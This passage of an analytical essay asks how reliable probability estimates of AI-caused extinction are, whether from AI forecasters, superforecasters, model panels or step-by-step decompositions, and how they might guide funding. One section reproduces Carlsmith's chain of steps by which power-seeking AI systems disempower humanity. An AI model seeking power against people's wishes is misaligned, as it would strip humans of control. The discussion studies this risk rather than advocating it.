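Dominus tested 527 entries, and 442 did significantly worse than the price. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Each passed when tested alone, which Dominus regards as fair because other people had singled out these two before the analysis.

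Improving on a market price takes skill, even when a system uses that price as an input. But extinction has no comparable price, so a system that works by adjusting the crowd's forecast would probably start from published estimates instead and partly repeat them.

### Which systems earned the record

The leading AI forecasters are usually ordinary language models inside a scaffold, a program that guides them through research. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one made by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It ran several copies of itself to research the question, cited 212 sources, and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, for $8. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three may be wrong, but each made a serious attempt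 to research the question.

Kauk's 10% came from models that answered a single prompt without searching the web. Many were old or cheap, and every model counted equally towards the median. The good record of Cassi's system is therefore little reason to trust the 10%.

The gap between ordinary models and specialised systems may be fairly small for the newest models. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put ordinary models about six months behind specialised ones. Searching the news also probably helps less with extinction than with next month's election. But without a price or good research, a model can do badly on market questions, as the baseline models' 51.5 shows. Putting the XPT's extinction questions to both kinds of system would show how much the research changes the answer.

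### What the tournament's first results show

The XPT allows a more direct test, because the same people made both short-range and extinction forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

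Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

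The experts gave the actual Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than expected. In the extreme case where they count as a single event, the evidence favours the experts' view by only about 4 to 1.

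Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The superforecasters expected slower change, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Their record may reflect this general habit as much as good judgement of each subject.

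The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are a reason to raise their extinction estimate, though perhaps not by much. Correcting those mistakes might have about the same effect as telling the superforecasters to assume that powerful AI would arrive, which raised their median only to 1%. None of the 38 questions tested anyone's judgement of whether such an AI would then kill everyone, so the experts' better forecasts of exam scores are weak evidence for their extinction estimate of 3%.

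The institute also checked whether more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions and small differences in accuracy, the institute could have missed a modest relationship. But so far the tournament gives no reason to prefer the extinction estimates of its best short-range forecasters.

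Over a short period, a forecaster whose probabilities are wrong can have a better record than one whose probabilities are right. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) describes a world with a 2% chance each year of a great catastrophe, such as a pandemic. About 82% of decades would pass without one. After such a decade, a forecaster who had said almost 0% every year would have a better record than one who had correctly said 2%.

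Metaculus encourages this habit in its own bots with a standard prompt, which includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for questions about the next quarter, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament ended in "no". On a question about an unprecedented disaster, it lowers the model's estimate before the model has considered any evidence.

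### The treaty that two AI forecasters doubted

Alexander also asked FutureSearch and Preseen for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. These estimates were unwelcome to Alexander, whose movement is putting much of its money and energy into such a treaty.

He decided not to give up hope. He argued that AI forecasters have earned their records on questions such as who will win an election, and that this treaty is too unlike those questions. He added that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. He also admitted that rejecting the systems the first time they seriously challenged his worldview was "a bad look".

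The evidence on AI progress supports his second reason. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had. AI forecasters seem to share this weakness. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. But a treaty also depends on politics, and AI experts have no comparable record of predicting what governments will do.

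His first reason, that the treaty is too unusual for AI forecasters, applies even more strongly to human extinction. Rival powers have negotiated many arms agreements, so a forecaster can at least look at how often such efforts succeed, but human extinction has no past cases. Anyone who accepts this reason should therefore be even less willing to rely on AI estimates of extinction, including those that support their own views.

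Discounting a forecast also doesn't provide a better one. The true chance of the treaty could be 10% or 0.1%, and we can't infer from the systems' lack of practice with such questions whether their estimates are too high or too low. It would be fairer to decide, before seeing a system's answers, which kinds of question it can be trusted with.

### Rare and distant events in simulated worlds

Unlike the usual test questions, extinction is unprecedented and possibly far in the future. Researchers can run simulations as often as they like, so they can use them to study how forecasting skill changes as events become rarer or more distant in time. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) did this with 24 language models.

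To test forecasts of rare events, the researchers used Micropolis, a free version of the city-building game SimCity in which disasters sometimes strike. They ran 15 cities for 20 or 30 game years, gave the models a written report on each city, and asked what would happen over the next three to ten years. Then they replayed each city's future 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happened in 15 replays, its probability was about 1.5%. Probabilities of real-world events can't be measured this way, and no ordinary forecasting tournament includes the thousand or so rare events needed to detect whether a forecaster consistently overestimates them.

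On 940 questions about events with a probability of 5% or less, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true probabilities averaged 1.5%. More capable models overestimated less, but none did better than a constant forecast of 5%. In the strategy game Freeciv, the average forecasts for rare events ranged from 13% to 34%, while the true probabilities averaged 2%.

These results suggest that the models' 10% estimate for extinction may be too high. But some of the overestimation comes from selecting questions by their true probability. Suppose half of the cities have a 1% chance of a flood and half have a 9% chance, and nothing in the reports shows which are which. A forecaster who says 5% for every city is perfectly calibrated. If researchers keep only the questions with true probabilities of 5% or less, only the 1% cities remain, and the forecaster appears to overestimate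 the risk fivefold. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the models saw only a partial description of each world, so some of the models' error may have been unavoidable.

A simple base rate from other simulated worlds is a better comparison, because it also leaves out much of what makes each world different. On rare events, 16 of the 24 models beat this base rate in Micropolis, and 9 did in Freeciv. So the models have some skill at forecasting rare events, but it is not dependable.

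Correcting the 10% by dividing it by the models' average exaggeration would be a mistake, because Lee and colleagues knew that the events in their test were rare, but we don't know how rare extinction is.

The models made the opposite mistake about quantities that grow, setting their estimates too low. In Freeciv, Lee and colleagues asked for values that the outcome should exceed no more than 25% of the time. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded them 56% of the time. With real data on measles in the United States between 1928 and 1962, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the models' values 82% of the time. An AI extinction forecast involves both a rare event and the possible growth of a technology, so it is unclear whether these errors would make the estimate too high or too low.

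Models also had trouble judging how much to change a forecast in response to new information. Lee and colleagues told them one true fact about a game's future and asked the same question again. When the fact made a clear difference, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often changed them by the wrong amount, and across all the questions their forecasts became no more accurate on average. This would be a serious weakness in a forecaster who had to revise an extinction estimate after a warning sign.

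Simulated cities are much simpler than the real world. Lee and colleagues also mostly used the lowest reasoning settings, without research scaffolds, so their results apply more to bare models like Kauk's than to Cassi's system. The study's overall ranking of models correlated strongly with Metaculus's (0.90) but only weakly with ForecastBench's (0.37).

The test of rare events would be more informative if it grouped questions by the model's forecast instead of the true probability. Researchers could also run the test on scaffolded systems, though this would cost more.

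Testing long-range forecasts against real events will take longer. ForecastBench includes questions that run up to ten years ahead, but most of those resolved so far had short horizons. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes dated forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and Metaculus users, but has not yet scored them. The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

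## Does breaking a catastrophe into smaller questions help?

Extinction is unlike any question in a forecaster's record, but some of the steps that might lead to it are more like questions forecasters have answered before. A researcher can divide a path to extinction into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these to get the probability of the whole path.

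Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against people's wishes. He breaks the catastrophe into steps and gives each one a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
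| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| They disempower all of humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's estimates is about 5%. Carlsmith calls the numbers subjective and unstable, but a reader who rejects the total can point to the step that seems wrong. Superforecasters who later estimated the same steps gave 25%, 5% and 40% for the last three and 1% overall. They differed most from Carlsmith, by a factor of eight, on whether the damage would grow until it disempowered everyone.

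The XPT forecasts can be split in a similar way. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% for catastrophe from AI and 0.38% for extinction, which implies that about 18% of such catastrophes would end in extinction. The AI specialists' medians, 12% and 3%, imply 25%. So the two groups disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about how likely such a catastrophe was to end in extinction. This calculation is rough because a ratio of two medians is not any one person's forecast.

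SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, uses nuclear power as its model in the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. In 1975 the United States regulator published the first systematic quantitative risk assessment for reactors. Critics attacked its probabilities, but it found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the major failures regulators had worried about. The Three Mile Island accident four years later began with such minor events. However, engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail, while few steps in a chain of events leading to extinction can be counted in that way.

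### How errors multiply

Suppose a disaster requires five steps, each with a true probability of 40% once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole chain is:

0.40⁵ ≈ 1.0%

If a forecaster overestimates every step by a factor of 1.5, each 40% becomes 60%:

0.60⁵ ≈ 7.8%

A forecaster who says 60% instead of 40% at each of five steps gets a total that is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times too high. One who underestimates every step by the same factor gets 0.13%. The two totals differ by a factor of 58, even though both forecasters made only modest errors at each step.

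Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of the five steps is equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, independently of the others, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. But one model that estimates all five steps may well err in the same direction on each, and so may several models trained on much the same text. Cho and Koshiyama found that most models give too much probability to the outcome named in a question, and every step in a chain like this names an outcome.

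### Steps with a common cause

Multiplication gives the right answer only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI is either hard or easy to control, and that both are equally likely. If it is hard, each of the five steps has a 70% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers any step on its own will correctly say 40%, and multiplying gives 1.0% again. The true chance of all five is:

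½ × 0.70⁵ + ½ × 0.10⁵ ≈ 8.4%

The simple product is eight times too low because each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the next step more likely. The correct conditional probabilities are 40%, 62.5%, 68.8%, 69.8% and 70%. A forecaster who answers 40% at every step has not fully accounted for the earlier steps having happened.

People call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and some critics suspected it in Carlsmith's estimate. In a comment on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith agreed that the worry was reasonable but replied that a single overall estimate can hide how many separate things must all happen. To partly address the worry, Carlsmith added an appendix that restated the argument in fewer steps and also reframed it as an argument that the catastrophe will not happen.

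The estimate also depends on which outcome is split into steps. Some reviewers argued that humanity's survival, rather than its ruin, requires many things to go right. If survival requires five independent safeguards to work, and each has an 80% chance of working, humanity has only a 33% chance of surviving. Estimates of risk therefore tend to be lower when the steps lead to disaster than when they lead to safety. Asking a model to estimate the risk both ways would be a useful consistency check.

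### Paths nobody drew

A chain covers one route to disaster. If there are others, the total risk is higher. Write p for the probability of the route in the model and λ for the probability that some unlisted route leads to the same outcome. If the two are independent, the total is:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − λ)

With p at 1% and λ at 3%, this is about 4%, so most of the risk comes from routes that nobody described. Risk modellers call λ a leak term. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set it to zero for simplicity but acknowledged that they had not listed every path. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the six steps, and calls this "especially unprincipled". That seems fair, since it is the kind of direct guess the chain was meant to replace.

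Splitting the steps more finely can make the problem worse. Murray and colleagues explain that an expert answering a broad question can draw on a general sense of all the ways something might happen, while a list of narrow steps will miss some of them. Experts may also picture different mechanisms when they answer narrow questions, so their combined answers may not describe a coherent scenario.

Language models are poor at predicting what their own forecasts will depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions many times each. They compared pairs of forecasts to find the factual questions on which the two disagreed. They also asked models to name these questions in advance, but the predictions matched the real disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. Before one game,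 a model named free throws as a possible deciding factor, but the forecasts disagreed about other things, such as how many turnovers one of the teams had forced in an earlier game.

Most of the models were small, and the question on which forecasts disagree may not be the one that determines the outcome. Still, when a model lays out its own chain of events leading to extinction, it may leave out considerations that would change its estimate.

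### A panel of language models

Someone still has to estimate the steps. The usual procedure for estimating quantities that nobody can measure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts make estimates alone, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise. This is slow and expensive. SaferAI spent eight weeks and $10,000 on a human panel for a single scenario, and Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues recruited 272 experts from around the world for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

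Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced all the people with language models:

1. They wrote five personas, descriptions of imaginary experts. Those for a study of sea levels included a specialist in Greenland's glaciers and a scientist who runs computer models of ice sheets.
2. A language model played each persona separately. It read the same evidence each time and gave an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
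3. A model acting as mediator summarised the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower ones, without naming the panellists.
4. Each panellist read the summary and confirmed or revised its estimate.
5. The researchers combined the final estimates, usually by taking the mean or median.

Nobody can observe the quantities that such a panel is meant to estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz propose two tests that any reliable estimator must pass. The panel must be accurate and well calibrated on similar quantities that people can measure, and its estimates must move in the right direction when it receives relevant evidence. Failing either test disqualifies a panel, but Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that passing both doesn't prove that its other estimates are right.

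The first test used published results on how often various AI systems succeed at computer security tasks. The panel estimated one system's hidden success rate from the other systems' results and a description of each system. Across three sets of tasks, the estimates of panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems.

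For the second test, the researchers removed the names and descriptions of the systems and tasks, leaving only the numbers. The correlations within each type of task fell to 0.30, −0.22 and −0.40. Restoring the names raised them to 0.71, 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the improvement came from the systems' names, so the panels relied heavily on knowing which systems were more capable.

The models also needed the other systems' results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked each model to recall the success rates on one set of tasks without any such results or descriptions, the average errors rose to 13.4 and 18.9 points. A panel asked about extinction would have plenty of descriptions, but no measured extinction rates for comparable cases.

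The panels were also too confident. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the task. These accuracy tests used a single round, without a mediator or any revision. The high correlations are therefore evidence that averaging five first estimates works well on this task, but the tests did not measure whether discussion among models improves those estimates.

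### Where model panels and human panels disagree

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts, this time with feedback and a second round. The first, by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, was about the chance that attackers could develop working malware with help from AI. The second was *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025. In the third, which Bamber and colleagues published in 2019, experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. The three repeats cost about $180 in total.

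| Quantity | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of developing malware: average distance from the first human panel | 16.6 points (second human panel) | 5.0 points | 12.8 points |
| Number of attackers if AI is very capable, starting from 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker a year if AI is very capable, starting from 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Sea-level rise from ice sheets by 2050 with high warming | 120 mm | About 65 mm | About 65 mm |

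The models generally agreed with people on probabilities. They disagreed most about open-ended counts and distant dates. For sea-level rise by 2300 under high warming, GPT-5.1's median was about half the experts' median, Claude's was close to the experts', and the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. The experts could be wrong too, but these conflicting estimates can't all be right, and estimates of this kind most resemble a forecast of extinction.

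The written reasons explained little of the differences. Both models mentioned limits such as law enforcement about equally often when estimating the number of attackers, yet reached very different numbers. Across all the ransomware estimates, the kinds of argument a panellist used explained only about 2% of the variation beyond what the panel and the question already explained.

On one question, feedback led a model to abandon a correct answer. The evidence for a ransomware scenario stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among them is $550,000. The human experts estimated the amount paid by victims who pay. Four of the five panellists in each model panel instead started from the average over all victims, about $165,000. The only Claude panellist who used the intended figure estimated $575,000, learned from the mediator's summary that this was unusually high, and lowered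 its answer to $275,000. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the one panellist with the right reading kept its answer and correctly explained why the others' were lower. Lorenz and Fritz noticed the problem because they could compare the models with human experts. After they clarified the question, every panellist started within 6% of $550,000.

Agreement after feedback is also weak evidence that a panel is right. In the first round, different personas played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the same persona played by different models differed by 4.8. Feedback reduced the gap between personas to 0.5 points, but the gap between models only to 4.4. Five personas played by one model are closer to a single adviser than to five independent ones. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and by the differences between models.

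A panel can also move its estimate in the right direction in response to evidence without it being clear whether the size of the change is right. Lorenz and Fritz gave the GPT-5.1 panel recent measurements showing that each ice sheet had departed from its earlier trend by only 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres of sea level. The panel's median estimate for 2300 with high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that this was the right amount.

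### When the parts agree and the total doesn't

The December 2025 study used language models on a larger scale, to estimate the yearly damage from nine types of cyberattack. It multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. It split the chance of success into a chain of steps. Nine human experts made estimates for one type of attack. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas to make estimates for all nine, including that one for comparison. They ran only one round with the model because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates.

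On the shared scenario, the models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. If two of the quantities in the product are 70% too low, the total is too low by a factor of 11, even if every probability is perfect:

0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

The totals did differ by about this much. In some cases, the experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the damage was more than ten times the models' estimate. The 6% figure is accurate, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it as the margin of error for the total.

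The models' answers also varied less than the experts'. The models' estimates of the danger sometimes fell as the hypothetical AI became more capable, perhaps because they depended too much on whether the particular task was relevant to the attack.

The models' overly narrow ranges also distorted the totals. As the AI became more capable, the experts allowed for more extreme damage, but the models' ranges showed no clear pattern. In two of the other scenarios, the calculated damage was lower with current AI than with no AI. One reason was that the models replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the average.

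### Is it better to ask directly?

There is some evidence that smaller questions help with ordinary forecasts. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, took 500 questions about events in late 2025 and had an AI system write three to five subquestions for each. GPT-5 researched and answered the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the answers to forecast the original question. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. However, the subquestions also added research, which GPT-5 did two days after the main research, so it may have found newer information. Gemini also made an overall judgement from the answers instead of multiplying them, so it could ignore a bad subquestion.

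Splitting a question doesn't supply knowledge that a model lacks. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes tests in which models received correct breakdowns of factual questions. The breakdowns helped some models organise facts they already knew. In other cases, a model answered the whole question correctly but failed when it had to find the intermediate facts.

In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one reader argued that asking experts directly about the total damage would be more accurate, because they could allow for things that a fixed formula leaves out, such as defenders spending more as attacks become costlier. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and are more likely to have the same scenario in mind. The reader was not persuaded, arguing that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about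 how to combine the steps, which the organisers have already decided for them.

SaferAI cited older studies that favour splitting, but it had not compared the two methods itself or checked its totals against real attacks. It also said it is taking a much more qualitative approach to the danger of losing control of AI, which is behind most of the language models' extinction estimates. SaferAI has not yet applied its step-by-step calculation to that danger.

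### The last step

The panels in *Scalable Delphi* did well at estimating success rates, but most of those rates were far above zero, and the systems were similar to others with known results. An average error of five percentage points is tolerable for such rates. But if the true chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction is 0.1%, an estimate of 5.1% is also off by five points and is 51 times too high. Adding one such estimate to a test with many ordinary ones would hardly change the correlation or the average error.

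Suppose that a panel estimates the first four steps of a chain perfectly, at 40% each. They multiply to 2.6%. The last step is whether the disaster kills everyone, and two panels give it 10% and 0.01%:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| First four steps together | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Last step | 10% | 0.01% |
| Extinction by this path | 0.26% | 0.00026% |

The totals differ by a factor of 1,000, as do the estimates of the last step. Both panels would have the same excellent record on everything measurable.

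Researchers could split the last step again, for example into whether a disaster reaches isolated populations and whether the survivors can feed themselves. Past epidemics and famines provide some evidence about each. But all of those disasters left survivors, so a panel would still have to extrapolate to one that leaves none.

Good estimates of the earlier steps can still set an upper limit on the answer. If the first four steps really have a combined probability of 2.6%, extinction by this path can't be more likely than that, however uncertain the last step is. A model that gave 10% for the same path would be wrong. But the limit doesn't apply to other paths to extinction, and the risk from this path could be close to 2.6% or thousands of times smaller.

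## Should these numbers influence which risks get priority?

A foundation or government that funds disaster prevention has to decide how to divide the money, even when no one can check the probabilities. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of a thousand could still be better than none, or it could give a guess too much influence. Two 2024 essays about human forecasts set out the opposing arguments.

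### The case against using them in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept extinction forecasts as an academic activity and think private decision makers may find them helpful, but they object to governments acting on them. Unlike a gambler picking a horse, a government has to justify its decisions, because in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing AI models openly, a median extinction forecast of 3% won't satisfy the people who wanted those models unless somebody can explain where the number came from.

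A good forecasting record on other questions doesn't replace that explanation. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, most people would ask for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that XPT participants gave for their forecasts and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet, because computers run faster in the cold.

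Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how officials would interpret the numbers. They think experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the United States Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.

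Officials who do take the numbers literally could justify almost any measure, because even a small probability multiplied by billions of lives gives a large expected death toll. That toll grows without limit if they also count everyone who might ever be born. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything a believer gives up. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk.

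A reader commenting on the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of evidence falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible rule for deciding what to do when evidence is poor, but it does not show that the danger is small.

### The case for stating a number

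Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that everybody who takes a position on AI policy already has some estimate in mind, and that a stated estimate is easier to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of possible risks and expect restrictions to increase the risk, so Hickman asks which range they mean and how large an increase they expect. Words such as "negligible" don't answer these questions, because people understand them very differently. The questions are fair, even though Hickman works for Metaculus, which has an interest in the answer.

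Hickman's best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before it, one magazine wrote that Russia probably wouldn't attack, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and a broadcaster ran a headline ruling it out. The combined forecast on Metaculus was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Anyone could see from the numbers how much more worried forecasters were becoming. But this example is persuasive because the invasion happened, whereas an extinction forecast could rise in the same way without anyone ever learning whether it should have.

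Another of Hickman's examples makes the case for numbers by accident. Two people disagree about the risk from AI, one putting it at one in a million and the other at 10%. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. Those three figures contradict each other. Even if such an attack came before every possible extinction, the sceptic's estimate after it could be at most:

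0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand

Hickman also mistakenly calls the thousandfold change a tenfold update. If the sceptic had promised only to become "much more concerned", nobody could have found either mistake.

The two sides agree more about what forecasting is good for. Hickman thinks it helps policymakers mainly by identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe, and that the details of people's p(doom) figures matter less. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting AI milestones, especially economic and social effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

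### What a decision already implies

A decision to spend money, or not to, does imply something about probability. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would remove 1% of the risk of extinction by AI. Count eight billion lives at a deliberately low $1 million each. The programme breaks even when the probability of extinction, p, satisfies:

p × 0.01 × 8 billion × $1 million = $1 billion

This gives a break-even probability of p = 0.00125%, or 1 in 80,000. An official who rejects the programme must believe that the risk is lower than this, that the programme would remove less than 1% of it, or that the money would do more good elsewhere. The XPT superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 300 times the break-even probability. The 10% from Kauk's language models is 8,000 times the break-even probability, although it covers a wider outcome. Both estimates are so far above break-even that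 choosing between them makes no difference to this decision.

The dispute is then about the 1%, which is no easier to establish. Nobody has a record of programmes that reduced extinction risk by a known amount, and a programme could even increase the risk. If restricting AI development increases the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a higher probability of extinction makes a restriction worse.

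The effect is so unclear because AI risk has no baseline without safety work, according to another comment under their essay. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to deflect it, and then how much a deflection would help. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a useful product. A model's answer of 10% doesn't include the amount of safety work assumed, so readers can't use it to estimate what additional safety work would achieve.

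### Dividing money among three risks

The value of spending on a risk is the probability of the risk, times the share of the risk that the money removes, times the stakes. For extinction, the stakes are the same whatever the cause. The table assumes that the same amount of money would remove 1% of any of the risks, and it counts only the eight billion people alive today.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | XPT superforecasters' median | Expected lives saved | If all the medians are ten times too high |
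|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 304,000 | 30,400 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 59,200 | 5,920 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 8,000 | 800 |

An error that affects all three estimates equally doesn't change their ranking. In a close example from the tournament, the AI specialists' median for AI and the experts' median for nuclear weapons were each between seven and eight times the superforecasters'. Someone dividing a fixed budget between those two risks would split it in nearly the same way with either set of numbers. A shared error still matters for the size of the budget, because the money could be spent on other things, such as hospitals.

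The ranking can change if the estimates exaggerate more salient dangers by a larger factor. AI (0.38%) falls behind nuclear war (0.074%) if its probability is exaggerated more than about 5.1 times as much as that of nuclear war, and behind engineered pathogens (0.01%) if it is exaggerated more than 38 times as much as theirs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the estimate is 50 times too high for AI, eight times too high for nuclear war and correct for pathogens. The true probabilities are then 0.0076%, 0.0093% and 0.01%, which reverses the ranking.

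It is unknown whether salience distorts extinction estimates at all. But a factor of five is small for this subject, where changing the answer format lowered the public's median estimate of extinction risk from AI by a factor of 600,000.

Differences in what the money can achieve could matter more than either kind of error. If the same sum removes 1% of the AI risk but 6% of the nuclear risk, nuclear war takes priority even if the medians are correct. One study suggests how wide such differences might be. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities in biology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts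 expected that combining screening of synthetic DNA orders with keeping the most advanced models closed and protected against misuse would bring the risk back close to its baseline.

Safeguards that cut a risk from 1.5% to 0.3% remove 80% of it. Removing the same share of the 0.01% extinction risk from engineered pathogens would save 640,000 expected lives, about twice as many as removing 1% of the AI risk. This calculation favors the safeguards, because they might do much less against the most extreme epidemics than against one that kills 100,000, and because it leaves out the cost of closing models and screening orders worldwide.

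In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses the same kind of reasoning to explain why mathematicians should work on AI safety. He writes that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. A cut of that size would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk but more than a quarter of the superforecasters' 0.38% risk, which is a large reduction to expect from mathematicians' work. If they instead removed 0.1% of the 0.38% risk, they would save about 30,000 expected lives, which would still be worth doing.

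### How the order depends on what counts

For catastrophe instead of extinction, the superforecasters put nuclear war (4%) ahead of AI (2.13%). Someone who cares about both extinction and lesser catastrophes has to combine the two sets of figures, and the result depends on how deadly the lesser ones are. If they kill a share f of humanity on average, the expected share killed is roughly:

- AI: 1.75% × f + 0.38%
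- Nuclear war: 3.93% × f + 0.074%

The 1.75% for AI and 3.93% for nuclear war are the catastrophe medians minus the extinction medians. The expected death tolls from the two risks are equal if the average catastrophe short of extinction kills about 14% of people. AI comes first if that share is lower, and nuclear war if it is higher. Because the definition of a catastrophe already requires 10% to die, nuclear war may well deserve more priority if only present lives count. How much weight to give future generations is a question of values that forecasts can't settle. People who give them great weight consider extinction far worse than any disaster with survivors, so they would put AI first.

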